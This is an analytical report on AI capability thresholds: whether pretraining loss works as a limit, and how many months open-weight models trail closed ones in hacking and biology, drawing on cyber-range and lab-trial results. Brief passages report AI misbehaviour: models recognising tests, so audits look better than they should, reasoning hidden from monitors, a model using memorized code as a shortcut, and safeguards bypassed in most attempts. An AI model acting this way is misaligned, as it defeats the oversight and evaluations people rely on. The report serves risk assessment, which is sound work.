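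In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, and he suggested limits that developers would agree not to cross until they can monitor AI better. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model has a loss of 0.732.

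Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool. It sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling the way benchmarks do. It could give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and a developer can measure it before the risks of reinforcement learning begin. He also thinks it reflects capability far better than training compute does. His objections concern its use as a limit, and the strongest of them rests on these figures, which 机器之心 reports:

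| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

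Kaplan also thinks developers can too easily make loss worse on purpose. A developer can raise the loss without harming the final model by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing by doing this.

He also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In an automated audit of four models that went through later training together, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, which could make its result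 look better than it should. OpenAI worries that stronger pretraining lets a model do more reasoning that its monitors can't see, and Kaplan concedes that there is evidence for this.

Numbers from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 60. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.60 and 0.40. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so they would look closer to any common limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone used the same text.

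The link between loss and capability also changes over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they are almost three years apart. A loss limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress made in those years. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But general capability scores did not accelerate as much. At the new rate, OpenAI's unreleased model would be two or three months away from a loss of 0.70.

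For nonproliferation, a limit on pretraining loss would also miss one of the main ways followers catch up. A follower that distils a stronger model after pretraining becomes more capable, but its pretraining loss doesn't change. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

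A government that wants a fixed capability threshold therefore has to test for the ability it fears. Compute and loss can help it decide which models to test first.

| Quantity | Who can measure it | When | How developers can game it | Fixed or moving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Before training | Move work to run time, relabel it, or distil a stronger model | The number is fixed, but the capability it allows rises |
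| Distance from the largest run | A regulator that knows both the leader's compute and the developer's | Before training | Understate compute, or benefit from a rival's oversized run | Moves with the largest run |
| Tested capability | Evaluators with good tools and full access | After at least some training | Elicit badly or suppress the skill during tests | Fixed if the standard and comparison group stay the same; moving if the rule ranks models |
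| Pretraining loss | The developer, on agreed text | During or after pretraining, before reinforcement learning | Worsen the number cheaply, or shift effort to reinforcement learning | The number is fixed, but the capability it allows rises |

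## How long do open-weight models take to reach dangerous hacking ability?

In 2026, the best open-weight models have been about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Most of the evidence comes from government testers who gave open and closed models the same tasks. But a fixed threshold depends on how long open models take to match one particular closed model, which can be more or less time than that. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

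### Counting back from a score

To compute a delay, take an open-weight model's score on a test and the date its weights became public. Then find the first closed model that scored at least as high. If the score is s:

delay = date of the open weights − date of the first closed model to score s or more

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. On December 3, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

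The delay is shortest when an open-weight model is released, then grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Some published figures measure the delay at release and others measure it to the current date, which accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between them.

Counting back also leaves out every level that no open-weight model has reached yet, and the delay for those levels is still growing. A delay of five months means that the best open-weight model today matches the best closed model of five months ago. Open-weight models will match today's best closed model in five months only if their developers keep up, though people often read the delay as a forecast that they will.

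In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average delay of four months for general ability, up from three months in October 2025. Raschka's figures for individual releases range from roughly two to six months: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026. The delay can be longer for single skills, such as about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

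### Four to seven months

The main estimate for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The estimate is based on two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 self-contained tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (figuring out how a finished program works). Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need up to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

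GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both of those models came out in February, so the delay was four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into from start to finish. "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That gives a delay of just under seven months.

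V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the hacking frontier even when it was new. So the lag of "four to seven months" applies to the best open-weight model at the time, and others are further behind.

AISI gives the range less weight than the 70 tasks because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long job. The difference matters for misuse because a moderately skilled person working with the model could redirect it if it lost track, but perhaps couldn't make up for missing skill.

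For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a delay of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests. Results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are consistent with this. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, scored 50.5 on a hacking test called CVE-Bench, while Claude Opus 4, released in May, scored 66.7. The delay in hacking was therefore more than five months and still growing. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Kimi came within a point of GPT-5, so a government that looked only at that test would have thought the delay had almost vanished.

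The delay has since shortened, although the evidence for 2026 comes from very few models. Two other estimates agree with AISI's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model's hacking ability as about equal to Opus 4.6's. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, estimates that GLM-5 trails the closed frontier by 5.7 months.

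AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, found that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would take, doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of roughly 2^(4/4.7) = 1.8 in four months and 2^(7/4.7) = 2.8 in seven. If the best closed model can handle three-hour tasks, the best open-weight model, four to seven months behind, can handle tasks of roughly 64 to 100 minutes, a difference that matters little for many of the jobs a criminal might want done.

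### Kimi K3 and full exploits

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. This time they compared it with the newest closed models instead of looking for an older model that it matched. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much models a few months apart can differ in ability.

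One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw). The leading US models reached the highest level, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

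On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. These averages understate the difference in work done because, according to TechInformed, the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

However, Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The best closed models managed six or seven. A success rate of 10% sounds low, but an attacker can try again, and ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 65% of the time. (A real network might notice the nine failures. And one success in ten runs is weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.)

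The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than on general tests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would learn little about exploits. If this is right, safeguards on closed models lengthen the delay before open-weight models gain dangerous skills, even though they can't stop copying in general.

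GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it lagged closed models less in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI found its hacking ability comparable to that of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. A developer can also train for hacking directly instead of copying the skill from others. Z.ai did this with its next model.

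### One model, several delays

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. The company announced the model on August 14, 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence, after an evaluation with vetted security partners.

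How long GLM-5.3 took to catch up with closed models depends heavily on the test. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, it scored 84.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5, a closed model from June. GLM-5.3's weights were released less than three months after that model.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a hacking version of Epoch AI's capability index and places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

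Barry's figure looks worse for open-weight models than AISI's, but much of the difference comes from how the time is counted. Barry's figure describes the position in mid-October, about seven weeks after the weights came out at the end of August. Among the models listed, the first to score at least 160 was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. The weights came out a little under five months after that announcement, which is within AISI's range.

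The security company Irregular found the longest delay between closed and open-weight models. It gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen closed models make the same kind of progress starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the delay on these scenarios could be as long as eight and a half months.

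Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 was behind therefore vary from under three months to over eight. The shortest comes from a test of finding known flaws, and the longest from a test of carrying an attack through to the end. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the cyber range. Open-weight models seem to catch up on individual skills before they catch up on combining them.

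### What distorts the figures

Closed models exist before they are released, so every delay between closed and open-weight models would be longer if measured from the day an ability first existed anywhere. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The right starting date depends on the purpose. Someone worried about theft should count from the day the developer has the weights, while someone measuring the time available for defence should count from the day defenders get access.

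An evaluator can also set the starting date too early or too late because a model can be updated without being renamed. After AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version that did better, including on a cyber range that no model had completed. An open-weight model might match the first version but not the newer one.

Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are, since the delays are longer on private general benchmarks. Irregular found a related problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model used code it had memorized in training. Comparing the altered code with the memorized original makes the flaw much easier to find. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the effect on the delay is uncertain. But the scores probably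 overstate how well both kinds of model find unknown flaws.

As AISI acknowledges, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task understates what any leading model can do. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that allowing GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed raised the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The newest models gain the most from extra tokens, so a tight limit can hide part of the frontier's lead and make open-weight models' delay in catching up look too short. AISI checked for this in July by repeating the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

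However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The way AISI and CAISI had to access Kimi K3 before its weights were released also limited their joint test of the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is much less certain than the estimates for other models.

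The largest reservation is about how well the tests measure danger. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a way in. A model that completes it can attack a small, poorly protected company once somebody has got it inside the network, but may not be able to attack a power grid or a bank. A delay measured on an easy network may also not apply to a well-defended one.

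An attacker who chooses an open-weight model gives up a few months of progress but pays less and avoids the safeguards on closed models. At list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

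### Has anyone matched Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic's researchers describe it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. They expected other models to gain the same ability, so the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme.

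Mythos Preview is a good test of a fixed threshold because its developer judged its hacking ability dangerous enough to withhold, and said so on a known date. If capability X is being "as good at hacking as Mythos Preview", when did an open-weight model first reach X?

The first claims that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview came within weeks of GLM-5.2's release in June. SecureWorld's *Alert* carried the headline that the model had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding". Ho, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Matching it at finding flaws is therefore little evidence that GLM-5.2 could exploit them, which was the ability that had worried Anthropic. GLM-5.2 was also much worse at completing whole attacks. It stopped at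 step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average, while Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six runs out of ten.

Later open-weight models came much closer:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | 6 of 10 runs | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", a second AISI range, complete attacks | 3 of 10 runs | None known |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | 165 | GLM-5.3: 160 |
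| Building exploits from start to finish | Yes, according to Anthropic | GLM-5.3: yes, according to Anthropic |
| "Doing Life", a newer AISI range, complete attacks | No known result; its successor Mythos 5 managed 2 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 |

On September 29, Anthropic researchers announced that models with similar abilities had arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without help. Simple methods got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open weights, but it also had a reason to say that nobody had caught up. Epoch AI has separately found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox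 security fixes into working exploits before users received the update.

GLM-5.3 still trails Mythos Preview by 5 points on Epoch AI's index, so the delay depends on whether "X" means being able to build a complete exploit at all or doing so as well as Mythos Preview. The basic ability became available in an open-weight model at the end of August, after a delay of a little under five months, but GLM-5.3 had not reached Mythos Preview's full standard.

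The strongest evidence on network attacks came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with the closed frontier of June 2026 on three new cyber ranges, which are better defended than the old ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the detailed results.

"Doing Life" is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. An attack on it takes 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and completed the attack in three of ten runs, while Mythos 5 reached step 19 on average and completed it in two of ten. A harder version starts the model outside the network with no passwords. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this version in one of ten runs, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Each successful run cost about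 $42. If failed runs cost the same, one success by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the easier version costs about $140 on average.

Neither model completed the third network, "Zero Energy", in twelve attempts. Its builders had not deliberately left a way in, and a security review had found no known route to compromising it. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed.

There were too few runs to distinguish between models that differ moderately. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The tie on "Zero Energy" is even less informative because both models failed every run. But nothing in the results suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker than Mythos 5 at this kind of attack. Faisal puts the delay at about four and a half months. It is nearly five months if counted to November 4, when the weights came out.

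Mythos 5 is the later model, so it is probably at least as good as Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks. If so, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at these attacks by November 4, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. This inference is indirect because it relies on Mythos 5 as an intermediate comparison. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" would test it more directly.

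AISI's December test did not cover exploit development, and Moonshot had tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing the model's ability to write working exploits unusually frank for a product launch. So Kimi K3.1 Pro may well be worse at exploits than GLM-5.3, even though it has the best results on networks of any open-weight model. Nobody has shown that any single open-weight model equals Mythos Preview at everything.

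Moonshot's choice also shows that the delay depends on developers' decisions as well as technical progress, since a developer that could match a dangerous level may choose not to release a model that does. This lengthens the delay only while every capable open-weight developer makes the same choice, and Z.ai had already chosen differently. Someone with the Kimi weights could also try to train the missing skill back in.

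### Average and particular delays

The average delay would have given a poor forecast for Mythos Preview. Ho found that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models follow the closed-model trend with a delay of four to seven months, they should take that delay plus the seven-month lead to match Mythos Preview. That is 11 to 14 months, or between March and June 2027.

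This expectation seemed reasonable in July 2026, when AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would reproduce the spring's jump, which GPT-5.5 had also made. By December, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the available ability had risen. In network attacks, at least, open-weight developers also made the jump, without the extra seven months' delay. The later date could still prove right for exploits written to Mythos Preview's full standard.

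A government with a fixed threshold can't rely on the average lag. A sudden advance may give it more time than usual if followers need to work out how the leader did it, or no extra time if they work it out quickly or copy it. The next case is GPT-6 Astra, which can break into a network that Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both failed to breach. AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's closed frontier during 2027.

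Saxe also disputes whether Mythos Preview marks the right level. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that most cybercrime isn't held back by any single difficult task, such as writing an advanced exploit. Criminals run long operations with many ordinary parts, so a model they can run privately that helps with most of these parts matters more than a stronger one they can't get. On this view, the dangerous level is that of GLM-5.2, and a threshold at the level of Mythos Preview would have come too late. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from June 2026, four months after closed models had reached its level on AISI's short tasks.

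## How long do open-weight models take to reach dangerous biological capability?

Open-weight models probably took between four and thirteen months to match the biological ability at which Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025. The range is wide because published tests of open-weight models show much less about biology than about hacking. It is also less certain than with hacking that this level of ability is dangerous. Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous, and in the largest laboratory trial so far, models of that generation did not help more novices finish the work.

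### Two precautionary decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Under the company's policy, a model gets these protections if it reaches a capability threshold, or if the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but applied it anyway. It released Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, under the older, weaker standard.

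The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, which are separate AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow class of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a file as large as the weights would take long enough for somebody to notice. These protections all depend on the developer keeping the weights to itself.

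Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the evidence behind the decision. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to comfortably outscoring them. In trials, Anthropic also gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude as well, without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Opus 4 scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures. But an earlier Claude had made no visible difference in a small 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight people did basic tasks. Anthropic therefore had almost no evidence that the model helped with laboratory work, despite good evidence that it helped with written plans.

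OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. On July 17, 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, and rated it "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and had chosen the rating as a precaution. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

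That summer, by contrast, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could lower barriers at several stages of an attack but did not reach the company's critical level, which requires a "substantial increase" in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. A government copying a developer's threshold into law at the time could have chosen one that a model had possibly crossed or one that no model had crossed.

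### Dating the first open-weight match

No published test shows when an open-weight model first equalled Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent in dangerous biology. The delays below are calculated from benchmark parity, so they don't measure when a dangerous ability became public.

The earliest plausible match is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, which scored within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge. The latest is GLM-5.2, from June 2026, which CAISI judged equal overall to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had already rated a predecessor of GPT-5.2 as High.

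| Starting point | Open-weight match | Delay | Evidence of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | About 6 months | Close to GPT-5 in general knowledge |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | About 4 months | Close to GPT-5 in general knowledge |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 13 months | Level with GPT-5.2 overall |
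| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 11 months | Level with GPT-5.2 overall |

The shorter delays are probably too short, because they rely on Kimi K2 Thinking's general knowledge, which poorly predicts skill at laboratory troubleshooting. The longer delays are probably too long. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 had already surpassed the models of the previous summer when it was released. The Next Web reported that SaferAI tested biology more directly and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so this also suggests that open-weight models crossed the 2025 level before June.

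A general estimate of the gap between open and closed models gives a date between the two. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. Counting from the release of Opus 4 gives a range of September 2025 to January 2026, and counting from the release of ChatGPT agent gives November 2025 to March 2026. The start of the first range looks too early, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was still below the closed model o3 in August 2025, and o3 was itself below High. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this was so even after the company had trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The best guess seems to be around the end of 2025.

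The US government's science tests suggest that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, with a standard error of about two points each. On exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as Opus 4.8. However, GPQA scores are near the ceiling, and the test covers physics and chemistry as well as biology. On FrontierScience, which has harder science problems, GLM-5.2 scored about five points below both closed models, a gap not much larger than the margin of error.

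There is little evidence on the biological capability of open-weight models released since June. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI in July focused on hacking. A researcher's blog post, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), reports a small comparison from September in which a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on a harmless question about a clinical laboratory method. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% at maximum effort, while Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 75% at high effort. One question and one grader can't establish parity, but the result fits the view that the gap in biological knowledge between open-weight and closed models is small.

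In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. For someone with bad intentions, the relevant frontier is the best model that will help, which may already be an open-weight one. The US government's testers found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Their test measured willingness and detail, not accuracy. SaferAI reported no refusals on its own dual-use biology tasks. Closed models' safeguards can also fail. UK AISI's experts have broken through the safeguards of every system they tested, but the best-defended one took them more than seven hours, and they expect a novice would need far longer.

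### What the tests measure

Most of these comparisons rest on tests. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory problems, many of them with a picture. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that the questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. Test-takers must select every correct statement from a list, which partly explains why experts average only 21.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest model, excluding questions it refused.

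The same assessment found no clear jump in biological ability. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and worse on two other tests of biological knowledge. If closed models are approaching a ceiling on these tests, equal scores will become weaker evidence of equal ability.

UK AISI goes beyond examinations by asking models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Graders score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked some of them in a laboratory. In another of its experiments, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those using only the internet. Models were still poor at some design work,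 such as joining pieces of DNA in the right order from start to finish.

In the newest tests, the model acts as a scientist. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments and another in which it carries out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. None of these tests involves a person doing physical lab work.

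### Trials with novices

Trials with people measure uplift, the help that AI gives beyond what the internet offers. Two trials published in February 2026 used mid-2025 models, the generation that prompted the companies' decisions, and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks either with or without it. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly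 90% said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the other trial, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants had equipment and supplies but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

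Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Among AI users, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The pooled estimate across all tasks was a 1.4-fold improvement with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

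The trial was too small to answer the question because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results still make a very large effect on ordinary laboratory tasks unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

A reanalysis of the participants' conversations found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe this as a second barrier, in addition to tacit knowledge (the practical skill people learn by doing), which had at first seemed the obvious explanation. They also found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. For example, newer models recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method, where a mid-2025 model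 had got both wrong. Better models remove this barrier, but they don't make novices less clumsy. UK AISI also reports from its internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it has published few details.

### Was the threshold in the right place?

The laboratory trial included Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. It therefore tested fairly directly the models that the companies had put under stricter protection, and it found no increase in the number of novices who could complete the whole task. On this evidence, the 2025 threshold was probably too low for a lone novice. A government that had adopted it as a fixed threshold would have been trying to contain a capability that didn't yet make such a person dangerous.

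The companies were not necessarily wrong, since they had said they were acting under uncertainty, and a closed developer can relax its safeguards later if the danger turns out to be smaller. But if the dangerous level lies above Opus 4, the delay of four to thirteen months measures how long open-weight models took to pass a warning sign. The delay for the dangerous level itself would start with some later closed model, and nobody has established which one.

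The trial also doesn't show that today's open-weight models are safe. The newest model in it was Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived in the final week. GLM-5.2 is about level with a model released four months after the trial ended, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since. Repeating the trial with current models would be a better guide to the threshold than more examinations.

The trial also covered only novices. METR (2026) warns that it provides little direct evidence about whether AI can help a team of experts do something new, which is harder to study because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define. People with laboratory experience can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. For them, the dangerous level of capability might be lower than for novices, and the 2025 threshold might have been about right or even too high.

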